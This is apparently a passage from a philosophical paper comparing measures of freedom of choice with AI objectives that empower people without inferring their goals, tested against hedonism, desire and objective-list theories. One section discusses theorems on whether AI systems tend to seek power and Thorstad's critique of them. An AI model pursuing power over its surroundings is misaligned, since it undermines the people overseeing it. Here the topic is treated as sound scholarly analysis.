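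Which evening offers more freedom depends on how much weight quantity gets relative to variety. If we leave specific value aside, score variety by the number of groups of similar options, and add q points for each option, then Evening A, with one group and five options, scores 1 + 5q. Evening B, with two groups and two options, scores 2 + 2q, so Evening A scores higher whenever q is greater than ⅓. On Garnett's account, the more strongly a person believes in neutrality, the more weight they should give to quantity, so an assistant with a strict enough belief in neutrality would arrange the television.

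This does not seem to make the measure fairer. Counting options is supposed to protect us in case we have sorted them by the wrong features, but a plain count is the right protection only for someone who has no idea which features matter, and hardly anyone is in that position. The place of a can in the fridge might matter to somebody, but the difference between Coke and milk is much more likely to. An observer could allow for mistakes by sorting the options in many ways and weighting each way by how plausible it is. This would give a more cautious measure of variety that does not count quantity separately and that depends on the observer's view of what might plausibly matter.

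### From citizens to theories of well-being

Carter, Sugden and Garnett are all concerned with neutrality between citizens' values. Premise (2) and conclusion (3) instead require neutrality between theories of well-being, which Carter's measure does not fully achieve.

The measure is neutral in content, which is much like the property Carter calls "value-free". Its formula has terms for space, time, probability and interference by other people.

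Measuring freedom by physical extent, as Carter does, does not give verdicts that are neutral among theories of well-being. Suppose that a bedridden person is in severe pain, and an assistant can either put a painkiller within reach or give the person a switch that opens and closes the heavy curtains. (Carter counts only obstacles that other people create, so the assistant would have to extend his measure to obstacles such as illness.) Taking the painkiller moves a small tablet a short way and changes some chemistry in the body, while the switch moves several square metres of cloth. An assistant that goes by physical extent will install the switch, but a hedonist would choose the painkiller. Desire theorists and objective-list theorists would probably agree with the hedonist here, though other cases divide them. The measure generally favours goods that involve moving a lot of matter, such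 as gardening or carpentry, over goods that people can enjoy sitting still, such as conversation, music and thought.

Neutrality in justification matters most of the three for conclusion (3). It is also where the change of subject from citizens to theories makes the biggest difference, because it weakens several of Garnett's reasons. Reciprocity protects people from coercion, but nobody wrongs hedonism by building an assistant that ignores it. Autonomy is on some objective lists, so a hedonist need not accept it as a reason. Knowledge and progress still count for something, because people who live in different ways provide evidence about which lives go well. But much of that benefit goes to other people, and conclusion (3) is about the person the assistant serves.

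The argument from fallibility holds up best. A developer who is unsure which theory of well-being is true has good reason to insure against choosing the wrong one. Insuring against that mistake would mean making sure that the person has something pleasant to do, something they want to do and something worth doing, if these turn out to be different. Adding more options, or options that take up more space, doesn't necessarily provide any of these.

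Neutrality between citizens may even favour desire theory over other theories of well-being. If one citizen loves opera and another loves boxing, a neutral state leaves each free to pursue what they love. A hedonist can accept this as a rule about how states should treat people, perhaps because officials are poor judges of other people's pleasures. But the further claim that each citizen's life goes better the more they get what they value is close to desire theory. A hedonist may reject that claim because both citizens might have been happier doing something else, such as gardening.

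## Weighting options by preferences and leaving out worthless ones

Suppose an assistant adds a sixth channel, showing only static, to Evening A. The evening now has six outcomes instead of five, so its score rises from 2.32 bits to 2.58. A thousand channels of static would raise the score to 9.97 bits, and Evening B would need more than a thousand activities to match it. Measuring physical extent would not fix this, because watching static involves as much light and thumb movement as watching a comedy.

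Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, retells a starker example from Sen. One person can choose among a great, a terrific and a wonderful option, and another among a bad, an awful and a dismal one. Counting options gives them equal freedom. A designer could reduce this problem by counting only up to some maximum, and Foster shows that such a rule satisfies slightly weaker versions of the axioms behind the cardinality ranking. But with a maximum of five, five channels of static still score as high as five good comedies.

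It seems simpler to leave the static out. Let w(x) be the weight of option x, and score a set by adding up the weights:

F(S) = Σ w(x), summed over every option x in S

A plain count gives every option a weight of 1. Leaving an option out gives it a weight of 0, so a designer who excludes options is already weighting them, though crudely. Suppes, in *Maximizing freedom of decision*, ranks sets of acts by how free they are, using standard axioms from measurement theory that could also serve for judgments of probability. Axioms like these govern how the weights combine, but they don't determine whose judgment the weights should reflect.

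### What the person wants now

The obvious judge is the person who will be choosing. If they would never watch static, it gets no weight. But someone who knows exactly what they want will pick one option, and by the same reasoning the others get no weight either. This leads to what economists call the indirect-utility ranking, which compares option sets by their best members. If u(x) is how highly the person ranks option x, then

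S ≽ T if and only if max u(S) ≥ max u(T)

Barberà and colleagues describe this as the natural ranking for someone who cares only about the final choice. The static adds nothing to Evening A, but neither do four of the five channels. If an exhausted person likes the comedy on channel 1 best, Evening A ranks first, and it would still rank first if channel 1 were the only option. This is an odd way to measure freedom of choice. Cote objects that if two people each had a single option, the one with the better option would count as having more freedom of choice, although neither has any choice.

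Sen accepts that implication when he compares being allowed only to walk home with being allowed only to hop home, because he would walk if he could choose. Cote replies that this makes the walk voluntary but not free, since Sen cannot choose how to get home in either case.

In 1991 Sen proposed a rule that uses preferences without ignoring every option but the best. On this rule, S offers at least as much freedom as T if we can pair every option in T with a different option in S that the person likes at least as much. Someone who prefers two of the channels to both the choir and the workshop has more freedom on Evening A. For a keen singer the evenings are unranked, because no channel matches the choir and Evening B has too few options to match five channels. But the rule again counts static as added freedom. We can pair each of the five good channels with itself and still have the static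 left over, so six channels rank strictly above five, and adding a thousand channels of static ranks higher still. Sen later tried to prevent this by requiring an improvement at every level, starting with the best option.

Other economists combine the quality of the best option with the number of options. One formula that Foster considers averages the number of options in a set with the number of options, across all sets, that its best member beats or ties. Suppose the keen singer ranks the choir first, the workshop second, then the five channels, and static last. The choir beats or ties all eight options, so Evening B scores (8 + 2)/2 = 5. The best channel beats or ties six, so Evening A scores (6 + 5)/2 = 5.5, or 6 with the static. Evening A scores higher, although the singer prefers both options on Evening B to every channel.

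Potoms and Lauwers (2013), in *Ranking opportunity sets, averaging versus preference for freedom*, propose a rule that takes into account how many options tie for best. This rule handles the static well. It counts five equally liked comedies as five, but if the person comes to like one of them very slightly more, the count drops to one. Such jumps are hard to avoid. Puppe proved that any preference-based ranking that meets a very mild condition of valuing freedom of choice is either discontinuous, so that a tiny change in the options can make it jump, or based on preferences that leave some pairs of options unranked.

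None of these formulas requires a desire theory of well-being. A hedonist could let u(x) be how pleasant the option is, and an objective-list theorist could let it be the friendship and skill that the option offers. The indirect-utility ranking then compares sets by max v(S), the quantity in premise (1). Each theorist will accept the resulting order of the two evenings. But each must first supply a full account of what is good for this person, and an option-counting objective was meant to work without that information.

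### What the person might come to want

Puppe's second possibility, preferences with gaps, is fairly common. Foster imagines Jill, a new graduate choosing an occupation. If she had a fixed and known preference for civil engineering, it would be hard to explain why the option of teaching would be valuable to her. But she has a good reason to want both options if she thinks she might turn out to prefer teaching.

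The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1995 that freedom "must be grounded in a multiplicity of preferences". His measure assigns a probability to each preference a person might have, then takes the probability-weighted average of the best option's value under each one. A set of options scores well if it contains a good option for each of those preferences. The static adds nothing as long as the person wouldn't choose it under any of them.

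But some people fall asleep to static. If the list includes an insomniac self with a probability of one in a hundred, the sixth channel gets a small weight. Foster shows that Arrow's measure gives the same ranking as a plain count if the list includes every logically possible ordering of the options, all equally likely, and each option's value is the number of options it beats or ties. Static is then worth as much as any other channel. So a designer can exclude worthless options only by ruling out, or treating as unlikely, the people who would want them.

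A desire theorist can readily accept a list of selves who want different things. A hedonist needs a list of selves who *enjoy* different things, which may not be the same list, since some people who long to join a choir would hate the rehearsals. An objective-list theorist has less use for either list. If company is good for people whether or not they want it, the choir deserves the same weight for every self who can take part.

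### What a reasonable person could want

An assistant that knows little about the person could instead ask what anyone in that position might sensibly want. Peter Jones and Robert Sugden proposed a test of this kind in 1982, and Cote explains how it works. We ignore what we know about the person's tastes and list the preference orderings that a reasonable person in the same circumstances might have. An option fails the test if no ordering on the list ranks it above the alternatives. To be reasonable, preferences must be intelligible to others as well as consistent. Someone who cared more about avoiding pain on Tuesdays than on Wednesdays could be consistent, but the rest of us wouldn't understand why the day mattered.

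Pattanaik and Xu (1998), in *On Preference and Freedom*, turn the idea into rankings. In the version that Cote discusses, max(S) is the set of options in S that at least one reasonable ordering puts first, and

S ≽ T if and only if max(S) has at least as many members as max(T)

If a reasonable person could like any of the five channels best, Evening A scores 5 and Evening B scores 2. Static no longer adds to the score, but each of the similar channels still does.

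Cote's objection to this rule is about excellent options. Suppose an old friend is in town for one night and could visit on Evening A, and any reasonable person would rather see the friend than watch television. The visit is now the only option that a reasonable ordering puts first. Evening A's score drops from 5 to 1, the score for having no choice at all, even though every channel is still available. An assistant that maximized this score would turn the friend away to keep it at 5.

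Costella (2023), in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, reviews the main proposals for what makes a preference reasonable. Some philosophers look for an objective standard. Others count a preference as reasonable if the person may hold it in future, if it is typical of the person's social group, or if enough people in society have it. No definition has won general agreement, and theorists of well-being would have reason to object to most of them. For instance, a desire theorist and an objective-list theorist would probably disagree about whether Rawls's mathematician who counts blades of grass is reasonable.

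Constanze Binder tried to avoid this dispute by deriving the standard from the person's own values or identities. Suppose someone is a parent, a singer and a football fan, and none of these identities ranks static above the choir. Then no reasonable preference for this person ranks static above the choir, though one might rank them equally. Where the identities disagree, any ordering consistent with what they agree on is reasonable. Costella points out that people would need to know how each of their deeper values ranks the options, and that outsiders would struggle to elicit those rankings.

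Sugden kept opportunity as the standard but moved away from judging people's desires. *The Metric of Opportunity* (1998) contrasts the older practice of evaluating social arrangements by how well they satisfy preferences with the newer one of looking at each individual's opportunities. In *Measuring Opportunity*, Sugden accepts that people often lack stable or consistent preferences, and he adopts the view, associated with David Hume, that reason cannot assess desires. He therefore wants to measure a person's opportunity to satisfy preferences in general, not just the ones they happen to have. This accommodates people with unusual preferences. But if no desire is open to rational criticism, a designer who excludes the static can justify doing so only on the grounds that few people want it, and some of the unconventional people Sugden wants to protect also have rare desires.

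### Essential options

Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, develop an idea of Puppe's from 1996. An option x is essential in a set S if removing it would leave the person with less freedom, that is, if S ≻ S − {x}. Write E(S) for the essential options in S. To compare two sets, Puppe and Xu pool them and count how many of the essential options in the pool each set contains:

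S ≽ T if and only if E(S ∪ T) has at least as many members in S as in T

Pooling solves the problem of the visiting friend. When we compare Evening A with and without the visit, the visit is the only essential option in the pool, so Evening A is freer with the visit.

The definition of "essential" relies on the notion of freedom the ranking is supposed to measure, so someone still has to decide which removals reduce freedom. If they all do, the rule just counts options, and if there is always exactly one essential option, it becomes the indirect-utility ranking. An intermediate rule could treat an option as essential if at least one preference ordering on a list ranks it first. The list might contain the orderings of the person's different selves, those of everyone in their society, or every ordering a reasonable person could have.

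With a list of this kind, the rule can produce a cyclic ranking. Suppose the assistant can also offer a third evening whose only option is a film at the cinema. Every ordering on the list ranks the film above all the channels, but some orderings put the choir first and others the workshop.

1. In the pool of Evening A and Evening B, every channel and both activities are essential. Evening A wins, 5 to 2.
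2. In the pool of Evening B and the film, all three options are essential. Evening B wins, 2 to 1.
3. In the pool of the film and Evening A, only the film is essential, because every ordering prefers it to television. The film wins, 1 to 0.

An assistant following the rule would replace the film with Evening B, Evening B with Evening A, and Evening A with the film, and report an improvement each time. Puppe and Xu prove that the rule is transitive only if the essential options in every set are the best ones on some single ranking, which need not be the person's own.

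A simple way to get a single ranking is to draw one line. Puppe and Xu consider someone who can't rank the options in general but can tell whether each is at least as good as some status quo. Only those that reach this standard are essential, unless none of the available options do, in which case they all are. (So of two hopeless evenings, the one with more static still wins.)

Suppose the status quo is an evening at home with an educational library book. The person is tired and would find any of the five comedies more pleasant than the book, but the choir and the workshop less pleasant. They want to see their niece's comedy, sing, or make something more than they want to read, but they want to read more than they want to see the other four comedies. An objective-list theorist who values company, skill and knowledge ranks the choir and the workshop above the book, and the comedies below it.

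| Who draws the line | Essential on Evening A | Essential on Evening B |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonist | 5 | 0 |
| Desire theorist | 1 | 2 |
| Objective-list theorist | 0 | 2 |
| Anything that at least one of them accepts | 5 | 2 |

All three theorists leave out the static, so the assistant can ignore it without choosing between them. They don't agree about any of the other seven options. If the assistant leaves out only what all three reject, it is back to counting five options against two, and if it keeps only what all three accept, it has no options left.

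### Learning to want less

Weighting options by a person's actual preferences has a further problem, which Isaiah Berlin noticed in his own early work. He had defined freedom as the absence of obstacles to what a person wants. On that definition, a slave who learns to want only what the master allows becomes free. Berlin thought this absurd, and in 1969 he revised his definition so that freedom depends on the options open to a person, whether or not the person wants them. Richard Arneson returned to the relation between freedom and desire in 1985, and the contented slave is still a problem for preference-based measures.

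Costella works through a milder case. Bob can become a doctor or a farmer and would rather be a doctor. A new government bans all universities that teach medicine, and Bob, who can now only farm, comes to prefer farming. Suppose we apply Puppe and Xu's rule and treat the options Bob likes best as the essential ones. By his old preferences, medicine is the only essential option in the pool, so he was freer before the ban, 1 to 0. By his new preferences, farming is the only essential option. Farming was available both before and after the ban, so the score is 1 to 1, and by this measure the ban has not made him less free.

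An assistant that used these weights would see no point in helping Bob study medicine abroad. Worse, if a person is about to lose an option, the assistant could keep the score up just as well by talking them out of wanting it.

Weights based on reasonable preferences avoid this result, since a reasonable person could want to be a doctor, but they require a standard of reasonableness. Costella thinks we can keep Bob's actual preferences if we use them to judge what his options let him express. Following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, she holds that people express what they care about through choices such as a job, a present for a partner or the colour of the curtains, and that they can do so only if they could have chosen something else. The option of medicine therefore matters to Bob even after he has come to prefer farming, because turning it down would show what farming means to him. A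 thousand channels of static would add very little on this view, because an option adds to self-expression only if it differs meaningfully from those already available.

This is a good explanation of what Bob has lost, but it isn't a loss to him on every theory of well-being. An objective list theorist could put self-expression on the list next to autonomy. A hedonist will say the ban did not make Bob's life worse if he is as happy on the farm as he would have been in a hospital. A desire theorist who looks only at Bob's present desires has to agree, but for one who looks at informed desires, the answer depends on whether he would still choose farming if he clearly remembered what drew him to medicine. All of them can condemn the government for taking away Bob's freedom, but they disagree about whether this reduced his well-being, which is the subject of conclusion (3).

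### More freedom or better freedom

Carter objects that all these weights, whoever supplies them, confuse more freedom with better freedom. Carter (1995) also argues, in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Freedom*, that they cause grave problems when we compare people. Suppose two neighbours are offered the same Evening B, and one loves singing while the other can't stand it. If their own preferences set the weights, the first neighbour is freer, although both have the same two options. An assistant that serves several people and tries to protect whoever has the least freedom would have to rely on comparisons like this one. Carter concludes that the measure must be purely empirical.

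Defenders of weights reply that we care about freedom because we want people to be able to live well, so a measure of freedom should take into account how well they can live. Foster argues that once we know what a person prefers, anyone who still treats all single options as equal has to explain why we should ignore that information.

Cote holds that better options make freedom more valuable without adding to it, and offers separate measures of freedom's amount and its value. The measure of amount ignores quality, because rewarding good options would settle by definition the disputed question of whether more freedom is better. Leaving aside how easily and securely a person can take each option, Cote measures the amount by the diversity of the options, D(S). If each option is a peg pushing up an elastic sheet, D(S) is the volume under the sheet. Pegs that stand far apart raise more of the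 sheet than pegs that stand close together, so a thousand identical channels of static produce hardly more volume than one.

For the value of freedom, Cote avoids preferences and uses responsibility. Someone who tells a white lie because the alternative was a broken arm has an excuse. Someone whose alternative was a free holiday in New Zealand has none, whatever they did. The quality of an option, v(x), is the share of relevant situations in which having it available would leave the person answerable for choosing something else. It runs from 0 to 1. The value of a set as freedom is then

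V(S) = (D(S) − 1) × Σ v(x)

where D(S) is 1 for a single option, so that having no choice has no value.

Suppose, with invented figures, that D is 1.5 for Evening A and 2 for Evening B, and that every option has full quality. Evening B offers more freedom, but Evening A's freedom is more valuable, at 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 compared with 1 × 2 = 2. An hour of static is dull but barely a burden to the viewer, so it would hardly ever excuse a wrong, and its quality is close to 1. If adding a thousand channels of static to Evening A raises D only from 1.5 to 1.6, the value of its freedom still rises to about 0.6 × 1,005, or 603. The worthless channels therefore change Cote's measure of the amount of freedom only slightly, but they greatly inflate the measure of its value.

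Gustafsson doubts that worthless options add any value. In his example, you have an orange, and someone offers you a choice between it and two others exactly like it. Nothing worth caring about has changed. Then one of the new oranges rots and the other dries out. That can't have improved your situation, so a choice between a good orange and two bad ones is no better than having the good one alone. Cote replies that even the first step makes you responsible for a tiny difference in how your life goes, and that the second makes you responsible for a larger one, since people sometimes choose badly, may take pride in choosing well, and some even want the freedom to be perverse.

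A hedonist will side with Gustafsson unless the pride is pleasant. A desire theorist can give the rotten oranges some weight if the person wants to be able to choose them. The reply works best for an objective-list theorist who thinks shaping one's own life is good in itself. But even then, one rotten orange is enough to make the choice of the fresh one yours, and it is hard to see what a thousand more would add.

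## The goals that AI objectives assume people might have

Arrow's measure of freedom needs a probability for each preference a person might have. AI objectives that avoid inferring a person's goals similarly need a goal distribution, which is a list of the goals a person might have with the weight the objective gives to each. This distribution is often harder to see than Arrow's probabilities.

Suppose an assistant can open one of two doors for someone. The first leads to outcomes x and y, and the second leads to outcome z. The person wants exactly one of the three. If the assistant treats the three as equally likely to be the goal, the first door leads to the goal with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3, so it opens the first. But if the person wants z with probability 0.8, and x and y with probability 0.1 each, the second door is better, because it leads to the goal with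 probability 0.8 rather than 0.2. An assistant that counts outcomes always opens the first door, but that door is the better choice only if the probability that the person wants z is below one half.

### Averaging over possible rewards

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, state their goal distribution openly. They wanted to know whether intelligent AI systems would tend to seek power over their surroundings, and they define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. A goal is a reward function, which gives each state of the world a number. For a reward function R, V\*(s) is the most reward that an agent starting in state s could collect, with rewards multiplied by γ for each step of delay. The power of a state is

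POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

where E is the average over the distribution of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the starting state, which the agent cannot affect. The factor in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. An agent that can only stay where it is has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. If it can choose between two states and stay in the one it picks, its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. With k states to choose from, its power is k/(k + 1). If each channel and each activity counts as one state, Evening A scores 5/6 and Evening B scores 2/3, so power ranks them the same way as a plain count.

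Turner and colleagues point out that a different distribution can reverse such results. If the only reward is for being shut down, the shutdown state has the highest possible power, even though an agent in it has no options. Similarly, if the only reward is for singing, Evening B scores 1 and Evening A scores 0.

Their main results therefore compare every version of a distribution that can be made by swapping the rewards among the states. If the options at one state include a copy of the options at another, at least as many versions favour the first state as favour the second. The first door's options include a copy of the second's, because x can stand in for z. The probability of 0.8 can belong to x, y or z. When it belongs to x or y, the goal is behind the first door with probability 0.9, so most versions favour that door. When it belongs to z, as it does for this person, the goal is behind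 the first door with probability 0.2.

Thorstad (2024) argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that these theorems tell us little about what AI systems will do. Suppose someone can help, mug, insult or murder an old lady. Most ways of swapping the moral values of these four acts would favor something other than helping, but that gives us no reason to expect a reasonably decent person not to help. Thorstad also objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about designers, while we want to know what will happen given the rewards designers actually choose.

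Thorstad's Dreamland example replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave. In each state the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of the options outside, so most reward functions now favour going in. Turner and colleagues could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much alike. Thorstad sympathizes with this reply but points out that it abandons the counting of states that their results depend on.

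The mathematics holds despite these criticisms, which concern AI systems that seek power for themselves. The Dreamland example applies equally to assistants, since an assistant that maximized a person's power under the uniform distribution would send that person to a large enough Dreamland. The objection about designers is weaker for assistants, because designers choose an AI system's rewards but not what its users want, and an assistant often has to help a stranger.

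### A theorem linking empowerment to reward

A theorem in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives option-counting objectives some formal support. It connects effective empowerment, which depends on how a person actually behaves, with the reward that the person obtains:

√E ≤ (β/e) × J

E is now the person's effective empowerment, summed over time with later steps counting for less. J is the person's average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. β measures how strongly the person favours better actions, and e is about 2.718. Rearranging gives J ≥ (e/β) × √E, so effective empowerment sets a minimum for average reward. If β is 2, average reward is at least 0.27 when effective empowerment is 0.04, and at least 0.54 when it is 0.16.

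The proof has two main steps. Myers and colleagues first argue that, over a long enough period, a person's actions carry no more information about the future than about what the person wants. They then show that actions can reveal much about what the person wants only if there is enough reward to gain. Someone who gains little by choosing one action over another will choose almost at random, so an observer will learn little from the choice.

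The theorem relies on four assumptions:

- Rewards are uniform over states. Every way of dividing a fixed total of reward among the states is equally likely.
- Every state is reachable. For some behaviour of the person and the assistant, each state has a chance of occurring.
- The person chooses better actions more often. The probability of an action is proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the reward the person can expect after taking it. If β is 2, an action worth 0.5 more than another is about 2.7 times as likely.
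- The objective looks far enough ahead, which means that γ is close to 1.

The proof also assumes that where the person started makes no difference in the long run. This fits badly with choices people cannot undo, such as leaving a career they trained for.

The first assumption is about how people's goals are distributed. If the five channels and two activities are the only states, then on average five-sevenths of the reward goes to television before the assistant has learned anything about the person. Myers and colleagues acknowledge that most other distributions would require a correction term that favours the states people are more likely to value. A designer would need information about people's goals to calculate that correction, and the objective was meant to work without that information.

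A higher minimum does not guarantee a higher average, either. As effective empowerment rises from 0.04 to 0.16, the average reward could fall from 0.9 to 0.6 without violating the theorem. The average also covers every reward function in the distribution, which Myers and colleagues suggest could describe uncertainty about one person's aims, a set of skills one person might try out, or a population with different aims. With a set of skills, the same person may lose on one project and gain on another, but in a population, those who want z can end up with nothing while the average rises.

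### Refining and extending the list of goals

Heitzig and Potham measure power using an explicit list of goals, each a set of states, and give every goal the same weight. They also require every state to belong to at least one possible goal. They call this axiom Coverage and describe it as a very weak form of agnosticism about goals. The axiom also prevents a person's power from being negative.

Coverage places few limits on the list of goals. A list whose only goal is "anything at all" satisfies it, and everyone then has log₂ 1 = 0 bits of power. A list with a separate goal for each state also satisfies it. Another axiom requires that adding a goal the person has no chance of attaining leave their power unchanged. A designer can still raise the person's score by adding any goal they can attain.

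A designer might try to avoid choosing by listing every possible set of outcomes. With seven outcomes, there are 127 non-empty sets. On Evening A, the person can attain the 124 sets that include a channel, which gives 6.95 bits. On Evening B, they can attain 96, which gives 6.58 bits. The gap between the evenings shrinks from 1.32 bits to 0.37.

This list also makes it hard to tell from the score whether a person has any choice. Someone who can watch only channel 1 attains the 64 sets that include it and scores 6 bits, not far below the score for all five channels. Heitzig and Potham designed their objective to protect a person's last bit of power, but on this list a person with no choice appears to have plenty of power left. Most of the extra goals are also ones that nobody has, such as wanting either channel 2 or the carpentry workshop but nothing else.

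Heitzig and Potham treat the simplest list of goals differently in their two papers. In 2025, they rejected making each final state a goal, partly because the list would not behave well when someone refined the world model. Goals that are larger sets of states avoid this problem. If the model starts to distinguish the chairs in the choir's hall, "sing with other people" can remain a single goal that now contains more states. But in an appendix to their 2026 paper, they consider making every state a goal after all, because a designer could misspecify or manipulate a separate list. Whoever builds the world model would then decide what counts as a goal, and the score would again depend on how finely that model divides outcomes.

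Heitzig and Potham also suggest replacing the equal sum with an average weighted by a goal distribution that the system updates as it learns about the person. A designer could then adjust how quickly the system learns and forgets to choose a point between a purely empowering system and one that helps with what the person seems to want. In the two-door example, equal weights put the first door 1 bit ahead, but if the system learns that z has a probability of 0.8, the second door is 2 bits ahead. This is a sensible improvement, but the system now has to estimate the person's goals. If it becomes certain of one goal, the score depends only on how reliably the person can attain that goal.

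### Weights learned from what people write

The coding assistant that stops at decisions also uses a goal distribution, though it has no list of goals. Measuring predictability exactly would require the programmer's own probabilities, which nobody has, so Ellis and colleagues use those of a pre-trained language model instead. The model learned its probabilities from what people have written, so the assistant treats common continuations as obvious and rare ones as decisions.

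Suppose someone replying to a job offer has typed "Thank you for offering me the position. I am", and the model assigns a 90% probability to words that accept the job. If the threshold is 80%, an assistant trained this way will treat acceptance as obvious and write it. Someone who wants to decline can easily delete the suggestion. The mistake would be harder to correct if the assistant had already sent the reply.

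Ellis and colleagues note that programming outside competitions may need a more robust estimate of likelihood. But a better estimate of what most people write may not help an unusual person. Also, the probability of a sentence reflects how often people write such things in similar contexts. This may be some evidence of what they want, but it does not show whether they enjoyed getting it or whether it was good for them.

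### Which theory of well-being does this resemble?

Heitzig and Potham relate power to the ability to bring about "any possible conditions a human might happen to desire". This idea is closest to desire theory. On most versions, a desire is satisfied when the world is the way the person wants it to be, even if the person never finds out. A goal defined as a set of states works the same way. The match is incomplete because the measure also counts goals the person does not have, such as gardening in the monk's case.

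What a hedonist values can count only if the description of a state includes experience. A robot that records just the channel and the person's location cannot distinguish a delighted viewer from a miserable one. If a designer adds a variable for pleasure and adds "enjoy the evening" to the seven existing goals, enjoyment becomes one goal of eight, whereas a hedonist would say it is the only one that matters.

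Goals in this measure are also all or nothing, so the person gets full credit as soon as a goal holds. A minute of contentment counts as much as a year of it unless the list has separate entries for them. The measure therefore leaves out duration and intensity, which Bentham used to value pleasures. Heitzig and Potham point out that the fixed scale from 0 to 1 has the advantage of preventing anyone from dominating the total by getting vastly more utility than everyone else. Hedonists may prefer reward functions, which allow for degrees and add up over time. They could use Turner and colleagues' formula but average only over reward functions that describe what the person might find pleasant.

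An objective-list theorist can influence the measure by including only friendship, knowledge and skill among the goals. Heitzig and Potham avoid this because a list of fundamental capabilities is difficult to compile. Even with such a list, a person would score higher on their measure for being able to make friends, whether or not they had any.

### Equal weights as an expression of ignorance

The best defence of equal weights is that an assistant with no evidence favouring one goal over another has no basis for weighting them unequally. Turner and colleagues' uniform distribution has the highest possible entropy for rewards between 0 and 1, so in that sense it is the weakest possible assumption about those rewards.

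But equal weights depend on how someone divides the outcomes, just as Basteck and Lojkine's argument from ignorance did. If x and y count as one outcome, the two doors tie at 1/2 each. If z counts as three outcomes, the second door leads, 3/5 to 2/5. Comparing every way of swapping the rewards doesn't remove this dependence, because the swaps are between states that someone has already separated. Dreamland reverses the result in the same way, by turning one state into many.

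Complete ignorance is also rare. Equal weights make a painful volume as likely to be someone's goal as a comfortable one, and holders of all three theories can reject that. A designer who knows nothing about the individual could still improve the weights by using general knowledge about people. But a hedonist would look for evidence about what people enjoy, a desire theorist would look for evidence about what they want, and an objective-list theorist would need a view about what is good for them.

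In 2025, Heitzig and Potham gave a different reason for equal weights. They want people to be able to correct the robot, so they have it assume that a person's goals might change at any time. This reason applies even when the assistant has good evidence about what the person wants today. Holders of any theory of well-being could accept some such caution, because people change their minds and assistants misread them. But the caution works against someone who has wanted z for years, because the assistant keeps opening the other door.

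## What a particular person can actually reach

On Evening B, nobody stops the person from going to the choir, but suppose the rehearsal room is up a flight of stairs that the person's bad knees let them climb only one evening in ten. The cardinality ranking still counts the choir as a full option. The choir would count for very little if we instead measured effective availability, which is the degree to which a particular person could succeed in taking an option, given that person's body, skills, knowledge and money.

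Schmidt's *Freedom and its Distribution* (2013) contrasts two views of freedom. The Constraint View requires only that nobody interfere, while the Ability View also requires that the person be able to do the thing. Schmidt equates freedom with ability, but still distinguishes people who have been made unfree from people who are merely unable. On this account, the stairs make this person unfree only if somebody could foreseeably have brought about a better distribution of freedom that let the person reach the choir. Deciding that requires a judgment about which distributions are better, whereas whether the person can climb the stairs looks like a plain fact. This makes effective availability attractive for an assistant meant to stay neutral.

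### Turning resources into a life

Amartya Sen developed the capability approach in the 1980s, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen’s Capability Approach*. It assesses people's situations by what they can do and be, and treats resources as means to that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* gives being well-nourished, getting married and travelling as examples of what people can do and be. These are capabilities if the person could achieve them by choosing to, and functionings once the person has achieved them. Conversion factors are the personal, social and environmental conditions that determine whether someone can turn a resource into a functioning.

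London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, apply the approach to AI assistance and write the conversion as a formula:

b = f(x; s, c)

Here x is the person's resources, including information and any AI system they can use. The conversion factors are the person's own characteristics, c, and the conditions of their society, s. The person uses the resources in some way, f, which results in a list of doings and beings, b. The capability set contains every b the person could get by choosing among the resources and uses within reach. For example, a two-storey house gives safe shelter to someone with strong legs, but the same house may stop doing so as they age.

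At the moment of choice, people can choose x and f but have to take c and s as they are. Over a longer period they can change both, for example by practising a skill or moving to another town. An assistant could help the would-be singer by paying someone to carry them upstairs, teaching them exercises for their knees, or persuading the owners of the hall to install a lift.

A capability set also contains trivial doings and beings, so anyone who uses it has to say which ones matter. Sen has refused to fix a list and prefers to leave the choice to public discussion. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, including bodily health, practical reason, play and affiliation with other people. Her list resembles an objective list of goods, except that people are entitled to the capabilities and don't have to use them.

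Carter asked in 2014 whether the capability approach is paternalist. If a government secures the capability to play because playing is good for people, it relies on a view of the good life even if it never makes anyone play. Carter argued that capability theorists could remove every trace of paternalism only by giving freedom non-specific value, meaning value that does not depend on what people are free to do. But that would bring back the problem of measuring freedom without judging the worth of those options.

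London and Heidari use Nussbaum's capabilities to set minimum thresholds. An AI system must leave a person at least one way of living that meets all the thresholds, but it may reduce the number of such ways if the person gets something in return. So their approach doesn't maximize options. Systems must also respect the person's considered life plan, which London and Heidari distinguish from passing preferences. For example, someone who could take time off may work long hours because the job fulfils them, and forcing them to rest would fail to respect their plan.

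This combines two theories of well-being. The thresholds work like an objective list, while the life plan is close to what an informed-desire theorist would look at. London and Heidari defend the thresholds on more neutral grounds, arguing that people who disagree about the good life all have an interest in being able to form, pursue and revise a plan of their own. A hedonist can agree that this ability is usually useful, but will deny that a contented person who never revises their plan is missing out.

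### Ignorance and incompetence as obstacles

Anyone who wants to count a person's options may have to take that person's abilities into account to get a finite number. Garnett (2007), in *Ignorance, Incompetence and the Concept of Liberty*, begins by distinguishing being free to go to the park, which requires only one open route, from having freedom of movement, which requires a wide range of movements. Someone in a straitjacket who can wiggle one finger is free to move but lacks freedom of movement. To measure a person's freedom of movement, we have to add up particular freedoms, but we can divide any movement into indefinitely many more specific ones.

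Carter stops the division with a grid of small cells, but Garnett objects that nothing justifies a finite cell size except the wish to make the calculation possible. Garnett would base the limit on the person's abilities. On the simple account he uses, someone is free to do a thing if and only if they would do it if they tried. Nobody can move an arm along a path specified down to the last particle, so we leave out movements described that precisely and count the most specific things the person can do on purpose.

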